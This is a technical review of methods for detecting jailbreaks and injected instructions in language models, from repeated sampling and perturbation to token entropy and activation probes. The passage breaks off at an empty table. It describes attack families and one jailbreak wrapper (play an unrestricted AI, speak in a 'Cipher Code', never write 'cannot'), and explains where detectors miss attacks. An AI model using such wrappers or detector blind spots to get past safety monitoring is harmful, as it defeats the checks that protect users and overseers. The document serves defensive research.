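SmoothLLM relies on the fragility of jailbreak prompts, but it does not measure how much the answers vary. Its result depends on whether most of the altered copies produce jailbroken answers, so ten refusals lead to the same result as nine refusals and one compliant answer.

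In the original tests, using more than six copies of the prompt with randomly replaced characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also describes character changes as effective against GCG and moderately effective against PAIR, and proposes changes that preserve meaning instead. Character changes also harm ordinary use because the model answers a damaged prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

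Later tests of SmoothLLM gave widely different results. Zhang and colleagues found that its best version caught 45% of attacks on GPT-3.5. *NegBLEURT Forest* reports that a smoothing detector of this type caught 98.5% of successful attacks on Gemma 2 9B but only 9.5% on Llama 2 7B. On Qwen2.5 72B, Yin and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.4%, but the defended system refused 96% of harmless prompts. Confused replies to garbled prompts may account for many of those refusals. Robey and colleagues had already noticed that heavy edits produced complaints from models about "a series of unrelated words and symbols", which some judges counted as jailbreaks. The same kind of reply can therefore count as a jailbreak under one judge and a refusal under another.

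### Testing how steeply the refusal rate changes

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) combines resampling with alteration. Its detector first draws ten answers to the unaltered prompt and searches them for refusal phrases. It rejects the prompt if *f*(*x*), the share of answers without such phrases, is below one half.

Prompts that pass go to a second test. Instead of editing the text, the detector adds the same small random vector to the embedding of every token, the list of numbers by which the model represents it. It then draws ten more answers and repeats this for ten random vectors *u*ᵢ. From the results it estimates a gradient, which describes how steeply the refusal rate changes around the prompt:

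*g* = Σᵢ [*f*(*x* + μ*u*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)] / μ × *u*ᵢ

Here μ is a step size of 0.02. A long vector *g* means tiny changes shift the refusal rate a lot, and the detector rejects the prompt if the length of *g* exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues use harmless prompts to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a target, usually 5%. The two tests need up to 110 answers in total, and the operator must have access to the model's embeddings.

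*g* can also be long when the model answers a prompt only some of the time. If the model answers a prompt 70% of the time and the added vectors don't affect that rate, two estimates of *f* from ten samples each would still typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. Dividing by 0.02 turns that into 10. If the model always answers the prompt, the chance difference is zero. The gradient test therefore detects unreliable jailbreaks as well as fragile ones.

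Across six kinds of attack, Gradient Cuff detected 88.3% of jailbreak prompts on Llama 2 7B and 74.3% on Vicuna 7B, with false-positive rates of 2.2% and 3.4%. On Vicuna, it too did worse on fluent text, detecting 89% of GCG prompts but only 69% of PAIR prompts and 57% of Tree of Attacks prompts. Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier, detected fewer attacks than Gradient Cuff on Llama 2 (76.0%) and slightly more on Vicuna (77.3%), with a false-positive rate of 4%.

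### Measuring the divergence between answers

JailGuard, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, uses the spread of the answers themselves. It has 18 ways of altering an input, which they call mutators. Ten work on images, for example by rotating or blurring them. The other eight work on text:

- Four make random changes to characters: they replace, insert or delete text, or add punctuation.
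- One replaces words with synonyms.
- One translates the prompt into a random language and back.
- Two make targeted replacements or insertions in the sentences whose words recur most often in the prompt.

The targeted mutators exploit repetition in role-play templates, one of which names its character, AIM, 19 times. They edit the three highest-scoring sentences at five times the normal rate. By default, JailGuard makes eight variants of a text prompt. For each, it chooses targeted insertion with probability 0.52, punctuation insertion with probability 0.24, or translation with probability 0.24.

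The model answers every variant once, and JailGuard turns each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. The cosine similarities between the answers form an eight-by-eight matrix *S*. JailGuard divides each row by its sum, so that row *i* becomes a distribution *Q*ᵢ describing how similar answer *i* is to every answer in the set. It then compares each pair of rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

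*D*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) log[*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*)]

JailGuard flags the prompt if any of these values reaches 0.02. It also flags any prompt whose eight answers all contain refusal phrases, whatever their divergence. This rule covers attacks that fail under every alteration.

The divergence score treats one odd answer differently from general variety, as these calculated examples show.

| Eight answers | Largest divergence | Mean pairwise distance |
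|---|---|---|
| Seven identical, one with similarity 0.7 to the rest | 0.031 | 0.075 |
| Seven identical, one with similarity 0.8 to the rest | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| Eight different poems, every pair with similarity 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.300 |

JailGuard would flag the single odd answer at a similarity of 0.7 but pass the poems, whereas mean pairwise distance ranks the poems as far more suspicious. This is an advantage for a jailbreak monitor, because harmless creative requests produce answers that all differ from one another, while a partly broken jailbreak may produce one refusal. But small changes in similarity can reverse both results. JailGuard misses the odd answer if its similarity to the others is 0.8, and it flags the poems if the similarity between them falls to 0.5, which raises their score to 0.077.

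Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 6,000 harmless text prompts and 4,000 attacks that had all succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half of the attacks were jailbreaks, and the rest inserted instructions to divert the model from its task. JailGuard caught 86.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the harmless prompts, for an overall accuracy of 86.1%. On images, with MiniGPT-4 as the target, it caught 88% of attacks and flagged 21% of harmless inputs. Because the attacks had all worked as written, these figures come closer to measuring harmful-output detection than results on plain harmful requests do.

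Many of the false alarms came from open-ended requests, such as one for names for a Telegram group. Answers to that request would differ even without alteration, so the divergence reflects ordinary sampling variation, not fragility. Using more variants makes false alarms more likely because JailGuard responds to the largest divergence. Going from 2 to 32 variants raised the share of text attacks caught from 66% to 100%, but for most mutators accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then fell. A harmless question about where Antarctica is got mostly similar answers, but with more variants an unusually worded answer could appear and push the divergence to 0.11.

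JailGuard has not transferred well to other models. In tests for *NegBLEURT Forest*, it caught 8% of successful attacks on Llama 2 and 42% on Gemma 2. *NegBLEURT Forest* attributes such differences partly to missing implementation details and unclear thresholds. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend retuning JailGuard for each system, which requires known attacks on that system.

### When opposite answers look alike

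An embedding can place "I can help with that" close to "I cannot help with that", because the sentences share a subject and most of their words. *NegBLEURT Forest*, published in November 2025, tests whether this closeness hides the disagreement that a jailbreak causes. The researchers collected 161 harmful prompts and labelled by hand whether each attack succeeded, because many prompts listed as successful in an existing dataset did not work consistently. They then altered the prompts by inserting, replacing or swapping text at six levels, from 1% to 25%, with ten variations at each level.

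To measure agreement, they calculated each answer's average similarity to the other answers and kept the highest average:

μ = maxᵢ [1/(*n* − 1)] Σ*ⱼ*≠ᵢ *S*(*R*ᵢ, *Rⱼ*)

This finds the most typical answer and measures how well it represents the rest. If six of ten answers refuse, and similarity is 1 between refusals and 0 otherwise, μ is 5/9, or 0.56.

When the researchers compared answers by cosine similarity, the scores for successful and failed attacks overlapped too much to tell them apart. They then used NegBLEURT, a model that compares two texts and is sensitive to negation, so contradictory sentences tend to score below zero. With this measure, answers to successful attacks agreed visibly less than answers to failed ones. This suggests that embedding-based detectors struggle partly because of how they compare answers, as Hoche and colleagues found for factual questions. But the gap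 narrowed when the prompt was heavily altered and the model's understanding of it began to vary. The researchers concluded that the agreement score was not reliable enough by itself.

The finished detector instead picks out the sentence that best expresses an answer's attitude and compares it with about 50 typical refusals, using both embeddings and NegBLEURT. Isolation Forest, an algorithm that identifies items that are easy to separate from the rest, then classifies the answer as an outlier or not. The score therefore depends on an answer's distance from typical refusals, rather than purely on how much the sampled answers differ.

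| Prompts | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 25% replaced | 0.870 | 0.820 |
| 25% inserted | 0.870 | 0.907 |
| 25% swapped | 0.913 | 0.876 |

The results on unaltered prompts are the most informative, since 46% of those attacks succeeded on Llama 2. The recall figures for the competing methods imply that only six of the 161 attacks still worked on Llama 2 after swapping. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right on 96% of the swapped prompts, more often than any method tested. The paper's combined accuracy of 0.933 for the four Llama 2 sets is also doubtful, because the four accuracies in the table average 0.887 and none is as high as 0.933.

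A larger problem for runtime use is that every prompt in the dataset is harmful. An answer to a harmful prompt that looks nothing like a refusal probably means that the attack worked, but the detector would presumably also flag a normal answer to a harmless request, such as one for a recipe. The detector could grade the results of known attacks, but a runtime monitor would first need another way to recognise harmful prompts.

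### Comparing a prompt with harmless counterparts

*MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's prompt unchanged and creates harmless sentences to compare with it, called "mirrors", which have about the same length and grammatical structure but different content. A mirror for "He makes a cake" would be another short sentence with a pronoun, verb, article and noun, in that order. A fine-tuned language model writes the candidates, and GPT-4o checks their length, grammar and sentiment.

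The model's answers to a prompt and its mirror cannot sensibly be compared, because the two texts ask for different things. Pu and colleagues compare the model's attention instead. As a language model processes each token, it distributes weights over the tokens in the input, and the entropy of these weights shows how widely its attention spreads. With ᾱ*ᵢⱼ* as the average weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, the attention entropy of token *i* is

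*H*ᵢ = −Σ*ⱼ* ᾱ*ᵢⱼ* log ᾱ*ᵢⱼ*

MirrorShield compares the prompt *p* with two mirrors, *l*₁ and *l*₂:

ratio = |*H*(*l*₁) − *H*(*l*₂)| / |*H*(*p*) − *H*(*l*₁)|

A harmless prompt should differ from a mirror about as much as the mirrors differ from each other, which gives a ratio near 1. If the mirrors differ by 0.08 and the prompt differs from the first mirror by 0.20, the ratio is 0.08/0.20, or 0.4. This is well below the best threshold of about 0.8, so MirrorShield treats the prompt as risky. It then simplifies the prompt and questions the model about it until the ratio rises, aiming to produce a safe answer instead of a refusal.

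The defence greatly reduced the average success of ten jailbreak methods:

| Model | No defence | MirrorShield |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5% | 0.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 73.4% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7% | 2.2% |

These rates include the effect of rewriting risky prompts, so they do not measure detection alone. In a separate test on Llama 2 with 200 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, the ratio classified 97% correctly. Pu and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever of several thresholds did best on those same prompts, so accuracy on new ones would probably be lower.

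The method also depends heavily on good mirrors. When mirrors did not have to match the prompt's length, all six attacks tested succeeded as often as with no defence. In an earlier version of *MirrorShield*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that the method may miss subtle manipulations that do not show up in attention patterns.

### How much comes from recognising refusals?

Gradient Cuff provides the best evidence on this point, because Hu and colleagues tested it with and without its gradient step.

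| Model | Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal count only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal count and gradient | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | Refusal count only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Refusal count and gradient | 74.3% | 3.4% |

On Llama 2, counting refusals accounts for about four-fifths of the detections. The model already refused these prompts more than half the time, so this step mostly detects attempts rather than successful jailbreaks. On Vicuna, which refuses less readily, the gradient step contributes 45 of the 74 percentage points in the detection rate. Measuring variation in behaviour therefore improves detection considerably on a weakly protected model, although the gradient test cannot distinguish fragility from indecision.

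Zhang and colleagues tested a version of JailGuard that kept the altered prompts but replaced the divergence score with a majority vote based on refusal phrases. The share of attacks caught fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. Much of that drop may come from inserted instructions, which made up half of the attacks. A model that ignores an inserted instruction normally carries on with its task instead of refusing, so a search for refusal phrases would usually miss the attack. If all the attacks that the vote caught were jailbreaks, it caught 84% of the jailbreaks. It also flagged about 5% of harmless prompts, compared with JailGuard's 14%. Measuring divergence clearly helps with inserted instructions, but its advantage on jailbreaks could be small. JailGuard has a separate rule for unanimous refusals, which makes the contribution of divergence harder to isolate.

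SmoothLLM works because jailbreak prompts are fragile, which it detects by checking whether altered copies of a prompt still produce jailbroken answers. *NegBLEURT Forest* gets its final accuracy from recognising refusals well. On Gemma 2, a simple search for refusal phrases was right 85.1% of the time on the unaltered prompts, close to the finished detector's 90.1%. On Llama 2, the phrase search was right only 43.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the finished detector, so most of the improvement there came from identifying refusals better. MirrorShield's detection step uses neither the spread of sampled answers nor refusals, so its success is little evidence about the usefulness of either.

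A direct test of altered prompts would run JailGuard once on eight answers to the original prompt and once on eight answers to altered copies, then compare the two scores at the same false-positive rate. The number of answers, the embedding and the refusal rule would be the same, so any improvement would come from fragility.

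## Can uncertainty be read from a single answer instead?

JailGuard draws eight answers to judge one prompt, and Gradient Cuff draws up to 110. Much of that sampling recovers information that the model has already computed. If a model begins its reply with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" the other half, a monitor could estimate those shares by drawing many answers, or read the two probabilities directly before the model picks a word. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation needed for semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times that of an ordinary answer, whereas reading the probabilities behind one answer adds very little.

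### Uncertain words and uncertain meanings

The easiest quantity to read from one answer is token entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. At a single position it is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. A model can be unsure how to phrase an answer without being unsure what to answer, so token entropy and semantic entropy can disagree. Two invented prompts show how.

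| Prompt | First token | Second token | Token entropy, first token | Semantic entropy, by stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always refused | "Sorry" or "I", equally likely | Continues the refusal | 0.69 | 0 |
| B, refused half the time | Always "I" | "can" or "can't", equally likely | 0 | 0.69 |

A monitor that used only the first token would flag A, where the model could word its refusal in two ways, and pass B, where it might comply.

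Reading further helps with B, because the token entropy rises to 0.69 at the second position. But each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Once the model has written "I can", the remaining probabilities describe only compliant answers and no longer show that half of the answers would have been refusals. A single answer therefore shows the split only at the token where it happens. In a reasoning model, that token may be far back in the reasoning, so the visible answer could look confident even if a fresh chain of reasoning would have ended differently.

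Measuring token entropy might also catch reliable jailbreaks that repeated sampling misses. A jailbreak that works every time produces no spread in stance, but the model's choice of words might still be uncertain, which would raise token entropy even in a single answer.

### SENTRY

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. They called it SENTRY, short for "semantic entropy-based attack recognition system". SENTRY draws only one answer, so it can't compare several. "Semantic" in its name refers to a set of weights that make some tokens count more than others.

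The model writes ten tokens, taking the most likely one each time. SENTRY then measures how much each token contributes to the meaning of its sentence *s*, by deleting the token and checking how similar the shortened sentence is to the original:

*R*ᵢ = 1 − | *g*(*s*, *s* without token *i*) |

Here *g* is the cosine similarity between the average word vectors of the two versions. Dividing each *R*ᵢ by the sum of them all gives weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1. The final score, TokenSAR, is the weighted average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities:

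TokenSAR = Σ *w*ᵢ × (−log *p*ᵢ)

In an invented example, a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95 and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its score is 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.29. With equal weights it would be 0.22. The weighted score is higher because the least probable token also matters most to the meaning.

TokenSAR ignores how the model spreads its probability over the tokens it did not generate, so strictly speaking it isn't an entropy. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 before weighting, whether the other half belongs to one other token or is split evenly among a thousand. The token entropy would be 0.69 in the first case and 4.15 in the second.

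Rubenbauer and colleagues compared 50 harmless requests, 50 plain harmful requests, and 50 harmful requests of the same kind wrapped in a jailbreak. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores. A jailbreak counts as successful if a search finds no refusal phrase in the answer.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
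| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

On Llama 3 8B, a score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%, and 0.44 to 64%. Nearly all the jailbreaks worked, yet the model was noticeably less sure of its words. This is some evidence, though not proof, that token uncertainty can catch jailbreaks even when the sampled answers all take the same stance. Always taking the most likely token hides how often the model would have refused under random sampling.

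### The threshold and the wrapper

SENTRY flags any prompt that scores above the third quartile of harmless prompts. The operator can set this threshold without collecting any attacks, but it necessarily flags about a quarter of harmless prompts, far more than an operator could accept in ordinary use. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught all 50 jailbreaks with a precision of 0.72, which means it also flagged about 19 of the other 100 prompts. The choice of threshold alone accounts for 12 or 13 of those false flags.

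Fifty prompts are also too few to set the threshold reliably. Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 prompts to set it at 0.21, and they regard that sample as fairly representative. But when they scored 2,000 prompts that Llama 3 8B did not refuse, taken from a public dataset, the interquartile mean was 0.24, so SENTRY would probably flag more than half of them at that threshold. Some of those 2,000 may be harmful prompts that the model answered. Raising the threshold to 0.34, the larger set's third quartile, would bring false alarms back to a quarter, but SENTRY would then miss slightly more than a quarter of the jailbreaks, because a quarter of them scored 0.33 or less.

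It is less clear what the score responds to. For most models, all 50 jailbreaks used one wrapper, and only the harmful request changed. In the wrapper, the attacker asks the model to play an unrestricted AI, proposes talking in a "Cipher Code", forbids words such as "cannot", and inserts colour names between strings of digits every few words. A prompt this strange could make any model uncertain how to begin its answer, even if the request inside were for a recipe. The obvious control would be harmless requests in the same wrapper, but neither of the paper's test sets includes them. On the DeepSeek model, both quartiles of the jailbreak scores were 0.81, so at least half of the attacks received practically the same score. This hints that the model opened its answer the same way whatever the attacker wanted. On Llama 2, a second wrapper, which also garbles the text by corrupting random characters,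 scored well above harmless prompts too, at 0.42 against 0.14.

Vicuna is the most important exception. Jailbreaks succeeded against it 96% of the time but scored 0.16, slightly less than harmless prompts. With the threshold in place, SENTRY caught only a third of the harmful prompts that Vicuna answered. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, caught 85% with higher precision, even though it too saw only ten tokens of each answer. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY did better than Llama Guard, which caught half.

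Rubenbauer and colleagues argue that SENTRY detects a by-product of safety training, which Vicuna largely lacks. This agrees with the competing-objectives account, in which a model never taught to refuse has no conflict to make it uncertain. But Mistral fits this explanation badly, because it answered 62% of the plain harmful requests, which suggests weak safety training, yet its scores on jailbreaks were almost five times its scores on harmless requests. Mistral has no standard refusal phrase, so the 62% may be too high. If it is roughly right, something other than a conflict with safety training raised the scores, plausibly the jailbreaks' odd wrapper.

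The phrase search can also count a refusal as a successful jailbreak. One of its phrases is "I cannot", but the wrapper tells the model never to write "cannot", so the search can miss a refusal worded another way. The effect looks small on Llama 3 8B, where reading the answers by hand gave 47 successes out of 50.

### A classifier for the first few tokens

SENTRY reduces ten tokens to one number. The detector in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps much more detail. It records the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer, which gives 250 numbers. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, learns from labelled examples to use these numbers to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. The motivation was again uncertainty, since the first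 token usually had only one or two strong candidates for harmless prompts and more for attacks.

The test included only attacks that Llama Guard judged successful against the target model, so the results apply to detecting harmful outputs. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prefixes with a genetic algorithm, and PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
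|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks, caught | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| AutoDAN attacks, caught | 100% | 95.8% |
| PAIR attacks, caught | not tested | 79.3% |
| PAP attacks, caught | not tested | 84.0% |
| General instructions, flagged | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| Factual questions, flagged | 0% | 11.7% |

Vicuna's output probabilities evidently contain information about attacks, although SENTRY found none using an average. A classifier can learn the shape of the distribution as well as its overall level, but it must be trained on examples of attacks.

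That turns out to be a serious limitation. Candogan and colleagues trained the detector for Vicuna on one kind of attack and tested it on others:

| Trained on | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | PAIR caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 34.0% | 13.3% | 82.7% |

The zeros suggest that the detector learns a separate pattern for each family of attack. If every jailbreak made the model uncertain in the same way, a detector trained on one kind would catch at least some of the others. Related attacks do share patterns, and training on PAIR was enough to catch 84% of PAP attacks, which also use a language model to write their prompts. Retraining the classifier takes seconds, as Candogan and colleagues point out, so an operator can add a new family quickly, but only after someone has noticed the attack.

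The detector has a similar problem with unfamiliar harmless prompts. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of programming tasks when its training data contained none. Adding 200 examples from each of two new harmless datasets, including the programming tasks, lowered this rate to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% even without the extra examples, so the problem seems to depend on the model.

A control experiment rules out the possibility that the classifier merely learned to recognise "Sure, here is", the opening that GCG and AutoDAN push the model to produce. Candogan and colleagues added an instruction to harmless prompts that made 96.5% of the answers begin with those words. The false-positive rate on Vicuna fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, whereas it would have risen if the classifier had been detecting the phrase.

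*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) describes Free Jailbreak Detection, which uses a similar effect. The system adds a short affirmative instruction before every prompt and reads the probability of the answer's first token. The instruction raises the model's confidence by different amounts for harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which widens the gap between them. The system also rescales the probabilities with a temperature to keep them from clustering near 1. It then flags any prompt whose first-token confidence falls below a threshold. This method needs no classifier, but it measures uncertainty only at the first token, and prompts A and B can make that measurement misleading.

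### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

The methods so far read the model's output probabilities. Another approach keeps semantic entropy as the goal and trains a probe on the model's internal activations to predict it. Kossen and colleagues introduced these semantic entropy probes in 2024 to detect hallucinations. The sampling happens only during training:

1. Give the model a question, let it write its most likely answer, and save the activations at one token.
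2. Draw ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that leaves the least variation within the two groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved activations.

In use, the probe needs one set of activations and no extra answers. It can also read the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Across models and question sets, probes reading near the end of the answer predicted the high or low label with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, and those reading the end of the prompt did only slightly worse. No step requires knowing the right answers.

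Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probe follows the model's uncertainty and not just the wording of the question. When they gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its true semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on such passages.

The probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers did when both were tested on an unfamiliar kind of question. For short answers from three small models, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher. The probes did not perform as well as semantic entropy computed from ten real samples.

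On biomedical questions, however, the probes for Llama 2 7B scored very high even in the model's earliest layers. Kossen and colleagues traced this to the many yes-or-no questions in that set. Such questions allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy, which means a probe that only recognised them would appear to measure uncertainty. Similarly, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in subject and style, so a jailbreak probe could learn those differences instead of disagreement.

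Even a perfect version of the original probes would only reproduce the semantic entropy that sampling gives, so as a jailbreak monitor it would also miss jailbreaks that always work.

Yigit and colleagues deal with this by changing the training label in their safety-weighted probes. They still sample answers and group them, but they train the probe to predict a "safety-aware" entropy score. The weighting has to reflect whether the answers fall into a safe group, which plain entropy does not measure. The probes are small neural networks that combine activations from several layers at the last token of the prompt. Yigit and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.2 3B with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts. They report an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%, where always answering "harmful" would be right 58% of the time. They also report that the probes use 100 times less computation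 than defences that draw many samples.

An AUROC of 0.989 is far better than any result for sampled semantic entropy on jailbreaks, but it is hard to attribute to disagreement. A model's activations also contain the harm signal that Chua and colleagues found, and a probe trained on labels that combine safety with entropy can rely on that signal alone. To find out what entropy contributes, researchers could train the same probe on the same activations three times, with labels for harmfulness alone, for plain semantic entropy, and for the weighted score. If the probe trained on harmfulness did as well as the one trained on the weighted score, the sampling during training would have added nothing.

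Ordinary activation probes are a strong alternative. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems in which a lightweight probe screens exchanges before any more compute-intensive classifier. It also reports that such probes resist jailbreaks while using orders of magnitude less compute than language-model classifiers.

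### Entropy across layers and tokens

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, look for uncertainty in the prompt, without using an answer. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and normally turns only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output. This gives a rough estimate of what the model would predict at that depth, from which a token entropy can be calculated for every position in the prompt.

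Their main finding is that the average of these entropies separates harmful prompts from harmless ones inconsistently across models, while the trend from one token to the next does better. The best trend measure on Llama and Qwen is monotonicity:

*M* = (steps at which entropy falls) / (all steps from one token to the next)

For Gemma, harmful prompts showed rising entropy, so there the measure counts rises. Nikolenko and colleagues fix the direction for each model using separate data. These are the average AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model, for harmful prompts from three standard collections:

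| Model | Against UltraChat and WildJailbreak harmless prompts | Against JailbreakBench harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, such as a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, resemble harmful ones in subject and phrasing. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse to this overlap and conclude that the measure reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful.

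Overlap alone would bring the AUROC down to 0.5. A value of 0.348 means that the measure usually rated harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. For Llama and the harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT collection, the AUROC was 0.09, so the measure separated the two sets well but in the wrong direction. That would make sense if the measure responded to something like length or sentence form, which differs between collections. The appendix contains more evidence for this. In Llama's first layer, where the model has done little processing, the largest entropy in the prompt separated the original sets with an AUROC of 0.930, almost as well as the featured measure. A longer prompt has more chances to contain one very uncertain token, so the largest entropy may largely be a measure of length. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with length and topic as future work.

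The experiment also provides little evidence about jailbreaks as such. The harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, and nobody checked whether the models complied. The Llama and Gemma versions are base models without safety training, so a conflict between safety and instruction-following cannot have produced the trend. The experiment therefore tests a form of attempt detection, and its success depends on which harmless prompts are included. In real chatbot traffic, those include questions about medical waste.

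A defence published in November 2026 starts from a similar difficulty. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use attention entropy, the quantity that MirrorShield compares between a prompt and its mirrors. They warn that its absolute level is not a reliable sign of risk, because a harmless prompt can spread the model's attention widely and a short or encoded attack can concentrate it. TERM therefore uses the prompt as its own baseline. At step *t* of the answer, it computes

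Δ*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ − *H*_base − δ

where *H*ₜ is the attention entropy over the most recent tokens, *H*_base is the same quantity for the end of the prompt, and δ is a small margin. If attention stays more diffuse than the baseline for many steps, TERM weakens or even reverses the change that one layer makes to the recent tokens, which is meant to steer the answer away from harm. Dang and colleagues note that harmless answers can also drift for many steps, and say that their signal is not a label of harmfulness. The calibration makes it safer to adjust an answer slightly, but it does not turn attention entropy into a detector that could block one.

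### What outside users can read

Companies that run their own models and people who download open ones can use any of these methods. But developers who build a product on a model run by another company see only what the company's interface returns.

| Method | What it reads | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SENTRY | Probabilities of the ten tokens written | Log-probabilities |
| Single-pass detection | The most likely tokens at the start of the answer | Log-probabilities, ideally for 50 tokens per position |
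| Free Jailbreak Detection | Probability of the first token, after rescaling | Output scores and control of the prompt |
| Semantic entropy probes, plain or safety-weighted | Activations at one token | Internal activations |
| Entropy across layers | Activations at every prompt token | Internal activations |
| TERM | Attention weights | Internal activations, and the ability to change them |

Single-pass detection can work with partial access. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues read 25 positions instead of five to compensate. The detector then caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, with false-positive rates of 10% to 13%. The GPT-4 figure comes from only 40 attacks. The detector caught all 25 AutoDAN prompts but only 9 of the 15 GCG prompts.

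Newer models have made this harder. Rubenbauer and colleagues say that most commercial interfaces return log-probabilities, though they did not test SENTRY through one. But on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that the GPT-5 series returns when a developer requests them. In January 2026, a developer posting in *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained log-probabilities from both models by switching off their reasoning, but received an empty list when also requesting answers in a fixed format. An outside developer who wants the model to reason would have to give up these methods, but could still use repeated sampling, which needs only the text of the answers.

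## Does disagreement reveal poisoned context, injected instructions or backdoors?

Some attacks on language models never involve a refusal. An attacker can insert a false statement into a harmless question, hide an instruction in a web page that an AI agent will read, or train a model to misbehave when a secret phrase appears. The user's request is usually harmless, so safety training doesn't lead the model to refuse it. If the sampled answers disagree, the cause must be something other than the conflict between safety and instruction-following that jailbreaks exploit.

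### False statements slipped into a question

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who sits between the user and the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. The attacker can read the question and add text to it, but never sees the answer. The added text was an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject of the question, or a statement about something unrelated. In one example, the question is who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. The right answer is Barbara McClintock, but the false statement names Marie Curie.

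The study covered seven models, from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o, and 3,000 factual questions. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions that it answered correctly without an attack. They then drew ten answers of one to three words to each attacked question and computed three measures of uncertainty. The first is token entropy, calculated from the ten likeliest tokens at each position and averaged over the answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, where *p*ₜ is the probability of the token written at position *t*, the other two are

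perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*ₜ)

token probability = (1/*T*) Σₜ *p*ₜ

The researchers averaged all three measures over the ten answers. None of them compares one answer with another, so they measure token uncertainty rather than spread among the answers. But when an answer is only a name, uncertainty about the first word is mostly uncertainty about the answer, so semantic entropy would probably give similar results.

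These are the average entropies for four of the models on TriviaQA, one of the three question sets:

| Model | No attack | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
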